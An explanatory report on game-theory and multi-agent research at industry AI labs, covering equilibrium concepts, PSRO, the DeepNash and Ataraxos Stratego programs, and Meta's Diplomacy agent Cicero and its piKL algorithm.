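# Game theory and multi-agent research teams inside industry AI labs

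## The research groups and the game theory they use

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends on what the others do. Algorithmic game theory studies the same situations with the tools of computer science. It is mainly about how to compute an equilibrium, in which no participant can gain by changing only their own strategy, and how to write rules under which self-interested participants produce a good outcome. Technology companies began hiring from this field in the 2000s because they sold advertising by auction. Later they wanted agents (programs that choose their own actions) that could play games such as poker and Diplomacy, a board game of alliances. More recently they have wanted language models that can act as agents alongside people and other models.

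In *Market Algorithms and Optimization Meeting*, a post on Google's research blog, Mirrokni and Muthukrishnan (2009) saw the advertising market, with its millions of advertisers and users, as a chance to test economic principles at that scale. The economist Preston McAfee, whose research includes auctions and pricing, joined Yahoo as chief economist in 2007 and moved to Google in 2012 and Microsoft in 2014, according to a profile by the Richmond Fed. By 2014, Google, Microsoft and Facebook were all selling ads by auction, though not all under the same rules, as Varian and Harris (2014) explain in *The VCG Auction in Theory and Practice*.

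### The groups

Two of the groups grew out of economics. Google Research's *Market algorithms* page describes a team that designs marketplaces for Google's products, mainly for advertising. The team also studies what it calls incentive-aware learning, which is learning from data when the people who supply it have a stake in the result and may distort it. Microsoft Research's *Economics and Computation* (2019) describes a group of economists and computer scientists in New England and New York. Since 2009 the group has taken postdoctoral researchers, who have no corporate duties and can work with company data, including data from advertising auctions. Most of these researchers have gone on to universities.

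The Game Theory and Multi-Agent team at DeepMind, now Google DeepMind, came from AI research instead. *Developing, Evaluating and Scaling Learning Agents in Multi-Agent Environments* (Gemp, Anthony and colleagues, 2022) is the team's own account of its work and has 27 authors. The team's main tool is deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network by rewarding it for good results. The team applies it to an unusually wide range of problems, including computing equilibria, negotiation, auction design and simulated football.

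Researchers at FAIR (Fundamental AI Research), Meta's general AI research lab, built agents for poker and Diplomacy, including Cicero, which negotiates with human players in ordinary language. Huang reported in *Meta Plans Fourth Restructuring of AI Efforts in Six Months* (2025) that FAIR would become one of four groups in the new Meta Superintelligence Labs and would work on longer-term research. Noam Brown, who had worked on both games at FAIR, moved to OpenAI and in 2024 began recruiting for a multi-agent team there. The Decoder's *What comes after o1* quotes his reason: "We view multi-agent as a path to even better AI reasoning."

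The economics groups mostly study markets of people and firms, while the AI laboratories build the players. Both use the same few concepts, and two games are enough to introduce most of them.

### Rock-paper-scissors

A game in the technical sense consists of players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. In rock-paper-scissors for a stake of one dollar, the player who chooses the row receives these payoffs:

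| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The column player receives the same number with the sign reversed, so this is a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain equals the other's loss.

In rock-paper-scissors played for a dollar a round, a player who always chooses rock follows a pure strategy and loses every round to an opponent who notices. A mixed strategy instead assigns a probability to each action. If the player chooses each action with probability one third, every reply earns the opponent zero on average, so it doesn't matter whether the opponent knows the strategy. This is minimax play, which means choosing the strategy whose worst case is least bad. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in every finite two-player zero-sum game, the highest average payoff one player can guarantee equals the lowest average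 payoff the opponent can hold that player to. Game theorists call this amount the value of the game, and in rock-paper-scissors it is zero.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. In two-player zero-sum games, the equilibrium strategies are exactly the minimax strategies, as Garrido-Merchán (2026) explains in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, a monograph on game theory and reinforcement learning. A player who uses one can therefore expect at least the value of the game without knowing anything about the opponent. However, an equilibrium strategy may fail to exploit an opponent's mistakes. In rock-paper-scissors, playing each move a third of the time has an expected payoff of zero, even against an opponent who always plays rock.

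Exploitability measures how far a strategy is from this ideal by how much a best-responding opponent can gain against it. *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Neller and Lanctot, 2013) uses a sample opponent who plays rock with probability 0.4 and paper and scissors with probability 0.3 each. Against this player, paper wins 0.4 of the time and loses 0.3 of the time, for an average gain of 0.1. Rock breaks even, and scissors loses 0.1 on average. The strategy's exploitability is therefore 0.1, compared with 1 for always playing rock and 0 for playing each move a third of the time.

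A program can learn such a strategy from its own play by tracking regret, which is how much more a player would have earned with the best fixed strategy in hindsight. Neller and Lanctot give the example of a player who chooses rock, meets paper and loses a dollar. Paper would have tied and scissors would have won, so the regret is 1 for not playing paper and 2 for not playing scissors. Regret matching then plays each action in proportion to its accumulated positive regret, so the player next chooses paper with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 2/3. If the player then plays scissors and loses to rock, the totals become 1 for rock, 3 for paper and 2 for scissors, and the new probabilities are 1/6, 3/6 and 2/6.

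The strategy from any single round is not safe, because an opponent who understood the procedure could run the same calculation and counter it. Self-play, in which an agent trains against copies or earlier versions of itself, makes the method useful.

### What self-play guarantees in a two-player zero-sum game

If both players in a two-player zero-sum game use an algorithm whose average regret shrinks towards zero, their average strategies approach a Nash equilibrium. Suppose that the row player has earned an average of v per round and that neither player's average regret exceeds a small number ε. Then no fixed action would have earned the row player more than v + ε per round against the column player's average strategy, and no fixed action by the column player would have held the row player's average strategy to less than v − ε. So neither player can gain more than 2ε by switching from their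 average strategy while the other keeps theirs, and the pair of average strategies approaches an equilibrium as ε shrinks.

The guarantee covers only suitable algorithms, and often only their average strategy over the whole of training. Garrido-Merchán ran multiplicative weights, a standard low-regret algorithm, in self-play on rock-paper-scissors, starting with each move played about a third of the time. After 2,000 steps, the current strategies' distance from equilibrium, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ), had risen from 0.036 to 1.202, although the averages still converge. The win rate would not have shown this drift, because the two copies' strategies rotate together and neither copy gains on the other, but the exploitability of the current strategy would have.

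This matters because a laboratory normally keeps the last version of a network, not an average of thousands. Researchers can train a separate network to imitate the average, or change the algorithm so that the final strategy converges too. One such change is KL regularisation, a penalty on Kullback–Leibler divergence that keeps the learned strategy close to a reference strategy. Practice also departs from the theorem because neural networks find best responses only approximately. Gemp and colleagues report that self-play with approximate best responses performs well "despite their lack of guarantees".

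### A prisoner's dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma each of two players can cooperate or defect. With the payoffs that Garrido-Merchán uses, the row player's first:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, a player gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the other player defects, a player gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection is better either way, so the only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection, where each player gets 1. Each would get 3 if both cooperated, but either could then gain 2 by switching to defection. This is a mixed-motive game, in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict.

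The tools from rock-paper-scissors still find the equilibrium here. A player who cooperated would have earned 2 more by defecting against a cooperator and 1 more by defecting against a defector, so a regret-minimising algorithm learns to defect. More training or a larger network would only make it defect more reliably. Minimax play also leads to defection, because defecting guarantees a payoff of at least 1, while cooperating can yield 0. A designer who asks only that the agents reach equilibrium therefore gets a total payoff of 2, when the agents could earn 6 by cooperating.

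There are two well-known ways to get the players to cooperate. The first is repeated play. If the players meet repeatedly and remember what happened, cooperation can become an equilibrium, because each can punish a defection later. Permanent defection is still an equilibrium too, and the definition of an equilibrium gives no reason to expect the better one. The second way is to change the rules, for example by adding a fine of 3 for each defection. Defecting then pays 2 against a cooperator and −2 against a defector, so cooperating is better in both cases. This is a simple case of mechanism design, which means choosing the rules of a game so that self-interested players produce a desired outcome. Auctions are a commercial example, in which the bidders are the players and the seller or platform sets the rules.

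### What disappears with more players or mixed motives

First, an equilibrium strategy no longer protects the player who uses it. In *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, MacQueen and Wright (2023) start with a game in which two players each earn 1 if they choose the same letter and 0 otherwise. In self-play, one learns to always choose a and the other learns to always choose b. Each has learned an equilibrium strategy, but both earn 0 when they play each other.

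A third player can do similar damage even when the payoffs still sum to zero. In another of MacQueen and Wright's games, one player may relax or defend, while two others may attack that player or each other. In one equilibrium, the first player relaxes, the other two attack each other to no effect, and everyone earns zero. Neither attacker gains by turning on the relaxed player alone, because the other attacker would then hit it unopposed. If both turn at once, they gain and the relaxed player takes two losses. Nash equilibrium allows this because it rules out only profitable changes by a single player.

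Equilibria also become harder to find and to choose between. A computer can find one efficiently in a two-player zero-sum game, but for other games the problem is PPAD-hard, which means that an efficient method would also solve a whole class of problems that have no known efficient solution. *Empirical Analysis of Fictitious Play for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Games* (2020) notes that different equilibria of the same game can be worth different amounts to the players. Neller and Lanctot give the example of a couple who want to spend the evening together, but one prefers a film and the other a football match. If they go to the same event, the person who prefers it earns 2 and the other earns 1. If they go to different events, both earn nothing. Going to either event together is an equilibrium. In a third equilibrium, each chooses at random but favours their preferred event,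 and they miss each other so often that each averages only 2/3.

The couple could do better by tossing a coin to decide where they both go, which gives each an average of 1.5. This is a correlated equilibrium, in which each player receives a recommended action from a shared signal and no player gains by deviating from it. Self-play outside two-player zero-sum games generally leads to a weaker form, the coarse correlated equilibrium, in which no player gains by committing to one fixed action before seeing the signal. In self-play, the shared history of training takes the place of the coin. MacQueen and Wright stress that this causes a problem at deployment, because new partners and opponents don't share that history, so the agent plays its strategy without the signal that made it sensible.

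How much this matters varies greatly from game to game. *Securing Equal Share* (2024) tested several forms of self-play on two small symmetric zero-sum games for more than two players, and none reliably secured an equal share, a payoff of zero. In the game with several equilibria, the starting point and chance could lead the learner to an equilibrium that lost against the opponents it was meant to face. DORA, an agent that learned Diplomacy by self-play, did well against copies of itself but poorly against agents that played like people. Yet self-play also produced programs that beat professionals at poker with more than two players, although no theorem guaranteed that it would. MacQueen and Wright offer a partial explanation. They prove that self-play still yields a strategy with limited losses against new opponents if the game is close to a sum of two-player zero-sum games and an equilibrium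 of the whole game is nearly an equilibrium of each two-player game. Their experiments on Leduc poker, a very small version of poker, suggest that the learning algorithms settle in a region of play with roughly that structure. Diplomacy is much less likely to have it because the game depends on alliances.

### Three degrees of connection to safety

Nobody devised these concepts for AI safety, the research on keeping AI systems from causing serious harm, and a company can use all of them without any interest in safety. Still, the two games might be connected to it. Minimax reasoning gives a bound on what an adversary can do to a system. The prisoner's dilemma is relevant to multi-agent safety, the study of harms that arise from interaction among AI agents, because each player follows its own incentives and the result is bad for both.

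The connection is weakest where researchers name safety, or good conduct among people, as a motive but would have built much the same thing without it. Gemp and colleagues, for example, describe cooperation between AI agents and their peers, human or artificial, as a key part of their motivation, but most of the work they summarise concerns equilibria, skills and benchmarks.

The connection is closer when the method is part of a safety research programme. Researchers then build and test it to supervise or restrain AI systems, and they evaluate it by whether it does so. One example is debate between two models in front of a weaker judge.

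The connection to safety is strongest when a developer uses the result to safeguard a real system, perhaps to monitor a deployed model or to inform a release decision. A successful experiment alone is not enough. Some research has none of these connections, at least by its stated purpose. Google Research describes the mission of its market algorithms team as efficient marketplaces, and Brown cited better reasoning in the announcement for OpenAI. But stated purposes are imperfect evidence, and companies publish little about what runs inside their products, so some work may be more closely connected to safety than an outsider can confirm.

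## DeepMind's work on computing equilibria

Researchers at DeepMind have tried two main ways to stop self-play from cycling through the same strategies, as it can in rock-paper-scissors. Policy-Space Response Oracles (PSRO), published in 2017, keeps the strategies a program has learned and computes how to mix them. For DeepNash, a 2022 program that plays the board game Stratego, they changed the payoffs during training so that learning converges.

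### Policy-Space Response Oracles

The simplest way to train several agents is to let each treat the others as part of its surroundings. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, found that such agents overfit to one another. They learn to play with the particular agents they trained with and do worse with others. PSRO trains each new strategy against a mixture of older ones instead. Researchers in this field call a strategy a policy, and in PSRO a policy is usually a neural network. The method repeats four steps:

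1. Play the policies in the population against each other and record the average payoffs in a table.
2. Treat the table as a small game in which each action is a choice of policy, and solve it, for example for a Nash equilibrium. The solution gives each policy a probability.
3. Train a new policy by reinforcement learning against opponents drawn with those probabilities. The opponents stay fixed, so this is an ordinary learning problem for a single agent.
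4. Add the new policy to the population and fill in the missing entries of the table.

Take a version of rock-paper-scissors in which rock wins two dollars from scissors and every other win is worth one dollar. The row player's payoffs are:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −2 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose each player starts with scissors as the only policy. The only solution is to play scissors every time. An opponent could gain 2 against it by playing rock, so the first round adds rock. In the small game between scissors and rock, rock always does better, so the new solution is to play rock every time. Its exploitability is 1, because paper beats it.

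The second round adds paper, and the solution becomes a mixture of rock with probability 1/4, paper with probability 1/2 and scissors with probability 1/4. Against this mixture, rock averages zero because half the time it loses 1 and a quarter of the time it wins 2. Paper and scissors also average zero, so the exploitability is zero and no new policy can improve on the solution.

PSRO needed all three actions in this game because the equilibrium uses all three. Lanctot and colleagues make the same point about ordinary rock-paper-scissors, but cite evidence that the equilibria of many longer games use fewer strategies. If the example had a fourth action that lost to everything, PSRO would never add it.

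PSRO's behaviour depends on the solver used in the second step. If the solver puts all the weight on the previous policy, PSRO becomes a chain of best responses, which cycles in rock-paper-scissors. Equal weights give fictitious play, an older method in which each player responds to the average of past play. With a Nash equilibrium, the new policy never trains against policies that the equilibrium gives zero probability, so Lanctot and colleagues gave every policy a minimum probability.

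With ten policies per player, the table has 100 combinations for two players and 100,000 for five. Lanctot and colleagues also built a version that trains a fixed number of policies in parallel and estimates the mixing probabilities without storing the table. According to Gemp and colleagues, later work by the team further reduced the computing resources needed by using one network to represent the whole population. Another of the team's variants, for games with more players or mixed motives, uses a correlated equilibrium instead of a Nash equilibrium.

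The same table can help to rank agents. In a tournament with one rock player, one paper player and two scissors players, rock has the best average result, but only because scissors entered twice. An equilibrium of the tournament table still gives rock, paper and scissors a third of the probability each, with the two scissors players sharing theirs. Gemp and colleagues describe ratings based on this idea as an alternative to Elo, the chess rating system, which ignores cycles like rock-paper-scissors.

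PSRO also influenced AlphaStar, DeepMind's much larger project on the video game StarCraft. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022) write in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* that AlphaStar beat top human players with a method inspired by PSRO. They add that such methods are slow and may need an enormous number of policies, and they chose a different approach for Stratego.

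### Why search methods from poker fail in Stratego

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different ranks on a board and tries to capture the opponent's flag. Players can see where the opposing pieces stand, but usually learn a piece's type only when it attacks or is attacked.

A chess program can search ahead from the current position because everything that matters is on the board. In games with hidden information, the value of a move also depends on what the player would have done with other cards or pieces. In poker, a large bet with a strong hand earns more if the player sometimes bets the same way with a weak hand, because the opponent then has a reason to call. Poker programs therefore search over all the hands the players might hold, given what everyone can see.

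The computation this search needs grows with the number of possibilities. Texas hold'em has 1,326 possible hands, while Stratego has more than 10³³ possible arrangements of one player's pieces, according to *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025). No computer can work through that many. Stratego games also often last hundreds of moves and don't break into manageable parts as poker does.

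Stratego's size also prevents anyone from calculating exactly how exploitable DeepNash is. The calculation requires finding the best response to its strategy, which Perolat and colleagues note is intractable in Stratego. For the same reason, they could not train DeepNash to minimise exploitability directly.

### Regularised Nash dynamics

DeepNash uses no search. It learns by self-play with a method called regularised Nash dynamics. Perolat and colleagues illustrate the method with matching pennies, a game in which two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins 1 if the coins match, and the second wins 1 if they differ. In the only equilibrium, each player chooses heads with probability one half.

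The method starts by transforming the reward. Each player has a reference strategy and pays a penalty for using an action more often than the reference does. If π(a) is the current probability of action a and π_ref(a) is its probability in the reference, the penalty for playing a is

η log(π(a) / π_ref(a)),

where η sets the strength. The opponent receives whatever the player pays, so the game stays zero-sum. The average penalty is η times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference, which makes this a form of KL regularisation. Perolat and colleagues set η to 0.2 and start with a reference that plays heads with probability 0.999. A player who switched to tails half the time would pay 0.2 × log(0.5/0.001), or about 1.24, each time tails came up. That is more than the player could win.

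Next, the players learn in the transformed game. Their strategies follow the replicator dynamics, a model from evolutionary game theory:

dπ(a)/dt = π(a) [Q(a) − average Q].

Here Q(a) is the expected payoff of action a, and the average is over the player's current strategy. Actions that do better than average become more common. In the original game these dynamics circle around the equilibrium, but the penalty makes them spiral into a single fixed point. The distance to that point shrinks exponentially, at a rate of at least η.

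The fixed point is not yet an equilibrium of the original game, because the reference still influences both players. The last step makes the fixed point the new reference and repeats the process. The first of the three fixed points below comes from Perolat and colleagues, and the other two come from solving the same equations for two more rounds.

| Round | Reference probability of heads (player 1, player 2) | Probability of heads at the fixed point (player 1, player 2) |
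|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.999, 0.999 | 0.90, 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.90, 0.26 | 0.47, 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.47, 0.39 | 0.48, 0.50 |

After three rounds, both players are close to one half. A larger η makes each round faster and more stable but keeps the players closer to the reference, so the method may need more rounds. The fixed points provably converge to the equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games of this simple kind.

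DeepNash replaces the exact calculations with a neural network that learns how to arrange and move the pieces. Training runs for a fixed number of steps per round, so it finds each fixed point only approximately. The network gives every legal move some probability, so it occasionally makes obvious mistakes. To reduce these, the researchers added rules that filter out very unlikely moves. The convergence proof doesn't cover these approximations, so the evidence for DeepNash's strength comes from its games.

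### DeepNash against programs and people

DeepNash won at least 97% of its games against each of eight existing Stratego programs, including all 30 against Probe, a three-time computer world champion. Perolat and colleagues didn't expect even a perfect equilibrium strategy to win every game. Most of the few losses they examined against the program Celsius1.1 came when that program's risky early captures happened to succeed.

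In April 2022, DeepNash played 50 ranked games against people on Gravon, an online games site, and won 42. That put it third in the site's 2022 and all-time rankings. In one game it used a Scout, a weak piece, to chase a strong one. The opponent apparently took the Scout for the highest-ranking piece and lost a Spy trying to capture it. Perolat and colleagues call this bluffing, though they say such words describe how a human observer might interpret the moves. Nobody had given the program examples of human play or programmed it to bluff.

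DeepMind declared Stratego mastered in its announcement, *Mastering Stratego, the classic game of imperfect information* (Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues, 2022). Sokota and colleagues dispute this. They report that most serious players had left Gravon by then, and that its final ranking for 2022 lists only 25 people. DeepNash's opponents also didn't know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for a weakness they could exploit repeatedly. Although Sokota and colleagues had built a rival program, DeepNash's later record supports them. In demonstration games at the 2023 world championship, it won 19 and lost 9, and most of the highest-ranked players who faced it beat it, so it was an expert player but not a superhuman one.

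### The 2025 Stratego system

The rival program, Ataraxos, came from researchers at four American universities. Like DeepNash, it learns by self-play with a penalty for straying from a reference strategy. DeepNash keeps the strength of the penalty fixed and changes the reference. Ataraxos keeps a nearly random reference for its moves, and as training goes on it weakens the penalty and makes smaller changes to the strategy. This schedule draws on earlier research by Sokota and co-authors including Marc Lanctot, who was first author on the PSRO paper.

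Ataraxos also searches during play. A second network predicts the opponent's hidden pieces from the game so far. Before each move, the program samples possible arrangements from this network and plays out the candidate moves up to 40 turns ahead. It then adjusts its strategy for the current move with one update step like those used in training. Because it samples arrangements, it doesn't need the full list that a poker-style search would.

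Search raised the program's Elo rating from 2095 to 2218. When Sokota and colleagues removed the penalty that keeps the search close to the trained strategy, the rating fell to 1733, well below its level without search. The search had overfitted to the way the network plays, and other opponents play differently.

In 2025 Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, and won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. The match was a much harder test than playing on Gravon because Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt, had three weeks to look for weaknesses and earned an extra $100 for each win. At that year's world championship, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 demonstration games.

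Training Ataraxos cost less than $8,000, compared with an estimated $3 million to $4.5 million for DeepNash at 2025 prices. The DeepNash estimate relies partly on a DeepNash author's memory of how long training took. Ataraxos also trained on far fewer games, about 160 million compared with 5.5 billion, so cheaper hardware explains only part of the difference in cost. Sokota and colleagues asked for a match between the two programs, but DeepMind replied that DeepNash's code no longer worked.

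The same design set records in Hanabi, a cooperative card game, and in *dou dizhu*, a Chinese card game in which two players team up against a third. But in Hanabi the program's partners were versions of itself, so the scores don't measure how well it would cooperate with unfamiliar partners.

Other researchers have found simpler or more general methods for games with hidden information. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program for an online strategy game in seven days on four graphics processors. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. In the conference version, Straka and Schmid report that they had dropped population-based training, the family of methods that includes PSRO, and found that a generic learning method was enough. Zhang and Sandholm (2026), in *General search techniques without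 common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, instead extended search. Their program reached superhuman play in Fog of War chess, in which players can't see the whole board.

### Language models that discover solving algorithms

Google DeepMind has since used language models to improve the algorithms themselves. In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program, building on the versions that score best. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro as the model and scored each program on how low its exploitability was in four small games.

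One target was counterfactual regret minimisation, a standard method for poker that applies regret matching separately at each decision. The language model could change how the algorithm adds up regrets, turns them into a strategy and averages strategies over time. Compared with established human designs, the resulting algorithm had the lowest exploitability on 15 of 18 games and ranked in the top three on all of them. The researchers also evolved new solvers for PSRO's payoff table.

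Li and colleagues then removed parts of the regret algorithm to see which mattered. The most important was a rule that leaves the first 500 of 1,000 rounds out of the average, so that poor early strategies don't affect the result. Without it, typical exploitability rose about a hundredfold on the 14 games not used in the search.

Other parts mainly fitted the four training games. Removing a component that tracks how much regrets fluctuate made exploitability about seven times higher on the training games, but only about 7% higher on the other games. A simplified version with only the essential parts did about six times worse than the original on the training games and about a quarter better on the others. The language model's algorithm contained useful ideas but was also tailored to the training games. The researchers could separate the two because these games are small enough to calculate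 exploitability exactly, which nobody could do for Stratego.

### The team's aims and where its members went

In a 2022 survey of its own work, the team described its "signature aim" as exploring complex multi-agent systems and using them as benchmarks to advance understanding. Computing equilibria was one of eight research areas in the survey, which also covered Diplomacy and social dilemmas. A section on "MA for Good" (multi-agent research for good) lists better traffic flow and pandemic preparedness as possible benefits, and describes the Cooperative AI Foundation as an independent body for advancing research on cooperation. The team did not list AI safety as a research area.

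Several of the people behind this work have left DeepMind. Karl Tuyls, who led the team, and Julien Perolat, the first author of the DeepNash paper, joined H, a French start-up. Tuyls was co-chief executive and Perolat led its multi-agent work, according to The Decoder's *Frontier action model AI startup H loses three founders*. H raised $220 million in May 2024 to build autonomous agents, and both men left three months later, as BNN Bloomberg's *Billionaire-Backed French AI Startup H Loses Most Co-Founders Months After Forming* (2024) reports. Tuyls then worked at Meta and in 2025 became chief technology officer for AI at imec, a Belgian semiconductor research centre. Laurent Sifre, another DeepNash author, stayed at H as chief technology officer.

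David Silver, a co-author of the PSRO and DeepNash papers, left to found Ineffable Intelligence (Kahn, 2026, *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*). The research continued after these departures. Lanctot and Daniel Hennes, both members of the team in 2022, were still at Google DeepMind when they worked with Li on the AlphaEvolve paper. In September 2025 the company was also advertising for an engineer for "Game Theory & Multi-Agent Systems" (DeepMind, 2025, *Research Engineer*).

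Thore Graepel, another PSRO author, has the clearest connection to safety. Graepel returned to Google DeepMind to lead a team on "post-AGI futures", the period after AI matches people across most tasks. Graepel also became a trustee of the Cooperative AI Foundation, which announced the appointment in *Thore Graepel Joins Board of Trustees*.

### The contribution to safety

The stated aim of this research is mostly to make AI more capable. Lanctot and colleagues begin their paper by saying that agents must learn to interact with others "to achieve general intelligence". Perolat and colleagues hoped that DeepNash would lead to new uses of reinforcement learning in large real-world problems. In August, Google DeepMind (2026) again described games as a source of its biggest AI breakthroughs. None of these sources reports using the methods to safeguard a deployed model or decide whether to release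 one.

The most useful idea for safety is to judge a system by its worst case. A high win rate can hide a serious weakness. For example, people have beaten strong Go programs with strategies that would fail against a relative beginner. Ars Technica's *Figuring out why AIs get flummoxed by some games* (2026) argues that finding such blind spots could become critical as people rely on AI for more kinds of problem. A system's worst case can be measured exactly only in small games. For Stratego, the best evidence comes from opponents like Niemeijer, who know what they are facing and have time and money to look for flaws. Even if such an opponent finds no weakness in 20 games, one may still exist.

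PSRO could make that search more systematic. One side of the game would be a language model, and the other a population of attackers, each trained to get past the model's current defences. *Policy Space Response Oracles* (2024), a survey of the method, cites a game-theoretic framework for red-teaming language models, which means attacking them to find harmful behaviour before others do. It also cites a paper on coordinating drones in air combat. A better equilibrium solver could help in either setting, so its effect on safety depends largely on who uses it and for what.

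## Meta's Diplomacy agent Cicero

Unlike Stratego, which has one opponent and no talking, Diplomacy has players negotiate with six opponents, and a player can seldom gain ground without help from at least one of them. Cicero, which Meta's FAIR lab announced in November 2022, was the first program to play the full game, including negotiation, at a strong human level. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues describe it in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*. Cicero depends on piKL, an algorithm that searches for strong moves while staying close to the way people play.

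### The rules of Diplomacy

The board is a map of Europe with 75 regions, 34 of which contain a supply centre. The seven players are Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia and Turkey. Each starts with three or four centres and one army or fleet per centre. Players who gain centres can build more units, and a player who holds 18 centres wins outright.

Before giving orders, players talk in private, two at a time, and may promise anything. Everyone then submits orders for all their units simultaneously. A unit can stay where it is, move to a neighbouring region, or support another unit's move or defence, and a fleet can carry an army across water. The game involves no luck. If a unit attacks an occupied region, the side with more support usually wins. Equal support usually leaves everyone in place, so a unit normally can't dislodge another on its own. That support can come from another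 player's unit, so much of the negotiation is about who will support whom.

Agreements in Diplomacy are not binding. A player who has promised to support an ally's attack with a unit can order that unit to invade the ally instead, and the ally finds out too late to respond that turn.

Most games end without an outright winner. Cicero's games stopped after the game year 1908. When nobody won, each player's share of the score was proportional to the square of their number of centres (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022, supplement). If three survivors hold 17, 10 and 7 centres, the squares are 289, 100 and 49, and the scores are 66%, 23% and 11%. The seven players' scores always add up to 100%, so the average is 14.3% and the game is zero-sum among all seven, but any two players can gain together at the expense of the rest.

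### Why self-play fails with human partners

FAIR began with "no-press" Diplomacy, in which players can communicate only through their moves. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (Gray, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) introduced its first agent, SearchBot. The team trained a neural network to imitate human players, using 46,148 games from the website webDiplomacy. A player often has more than 10²⁰ possible combinations of orders, so on each turn SearchBot considers only the ones this network rates most likely for each player. It then runs regret matching to find an approximate equilibrium among them, assuming that everyone will play like the imitation network on later turns.

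Although regret matching is not guaranteed to find a Nash equilibrium with seven players, SearchBot averaged a score of 26.6% in 116 anonymous games against people and ranked 17th of 901 no-press players on the site.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, then removed the human data. Their agent, DORA, learned only by self-play. In a two-player variant, France against Austria, it averaged 87% over 26 games against leading human players. (It was still exploitable: an opponent trained specifically against it won more than 85% of the time.) In the seven-player game, the results depended heavily on the company:

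| One player | Six opponents | Score of the one player |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| Self-play agent that started from human play | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Self-play agent that started from human play | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA scored below average against SearchBot, which had learned from people, and against versions of itself from a separate training run. Bakhtin and colleagues infer that self-play reaches different equilibria in different runs.

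An attack by two allies shows how this can happen. One unit must move and the other must support it, and the support counts only if it matches the move exactly. Either division of roles works if both players expect it, but if each expects the other to move, there is no attack. The game where two players must choose the same letter poses the same problem, but a game of Diplomacy contains many such choices, and people have conventions for only some of them.

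An agent can play its own equilibrium perfectly and still misunderstand its partners, so more computing power would not solve the problem. Language is the extreme case, because a program that learned to communicate by exchanging messages only with copies of itself would almost certainly not end up using English.

### How piKL balances strength and human-like play

An agent that only imitates people avoids this problem but also copies their mistakes. piKL, which Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, introduced, combines imitation with search. Let τ(a) be the probability that a person would choose action a, according to an imitation network, and let Q(a) be the expected value of that action. The player looks for probabilities π(a) that maximise

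Σ π(a) Q(a) − λ Σ π(a) log(π(a) / τ(a)).

The first sum is the expected value. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from human play, and λ sets its weight. DeepNash uses the same kind of penalty, but piKL's reference comes from human play and stays fixed.

To solve for π, suppose the player shifts a little probability from action b to action a. The objective then changes at the rate

[Q(a) − λ log(π(a) / τ(a))] − [Q(b) − λ log(π(b) / τ(b))].

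At the maximum, no such shift can help, so the quantity in brackets must equal the same constant c for every action:

Q(a) − λ log(π(a) / τ(a)) = c.

Rearranging gives π(a) = τ(a) exp((Q(a) − c) / λ). The constant only makes the probabilities add up to one, so

π(a) ∝ τ(a) exp(Q(a) / λ).

An action's probability is therefore proportional to its human probability times a factor that grows exponentially with its value. Suppose a player has three options, with values given as expected final scores:

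| Action | Human probability | Value | piKL, λ = 0.1 | piKL, λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold position | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.61 | 0.04 |
| Support an ally's attack | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.88 |
| Make an unusual attack | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

Only the differences between the values affect the result, so 0.18 can be subtracted from each. With λ = 0.01, the three weights are 0.70 × e⁰ = 0.70, 0.29 × e⁴ = 15.8 and 0.01 × e⁵ = 1.5. Dividing each weight by their sum gives the last column.

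With λ = 0.1, the player mostly does what people do. With λ = 0.01, it gives up the weak but popular option and usually supports the ally. The unusual attack is worth 0.01 more than the support, but this advantage multiplies the attack's weight by only e, or about 2.7, while people choose the support 29 times as often. With λ = 0.001, the same advantage multiplies that weight by about 22,000, so the player almost always makes the unusual attack.

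In a real game, Q(a) depends on what the other players do, and piKL predicts their play with the same formula. In each round, it calculates the value of each player's actions against the others' average strategies so far, applies the formula and adds the resulting strategies to the averages. Jacob and colleagues prove that each player's average regret shrinks towards zero when the penalty counts as part of the payoff. In two-player zero-sum games, the average strategies approach an approximate Nash equilibrium of the original game, with an error bound proportional to λ.

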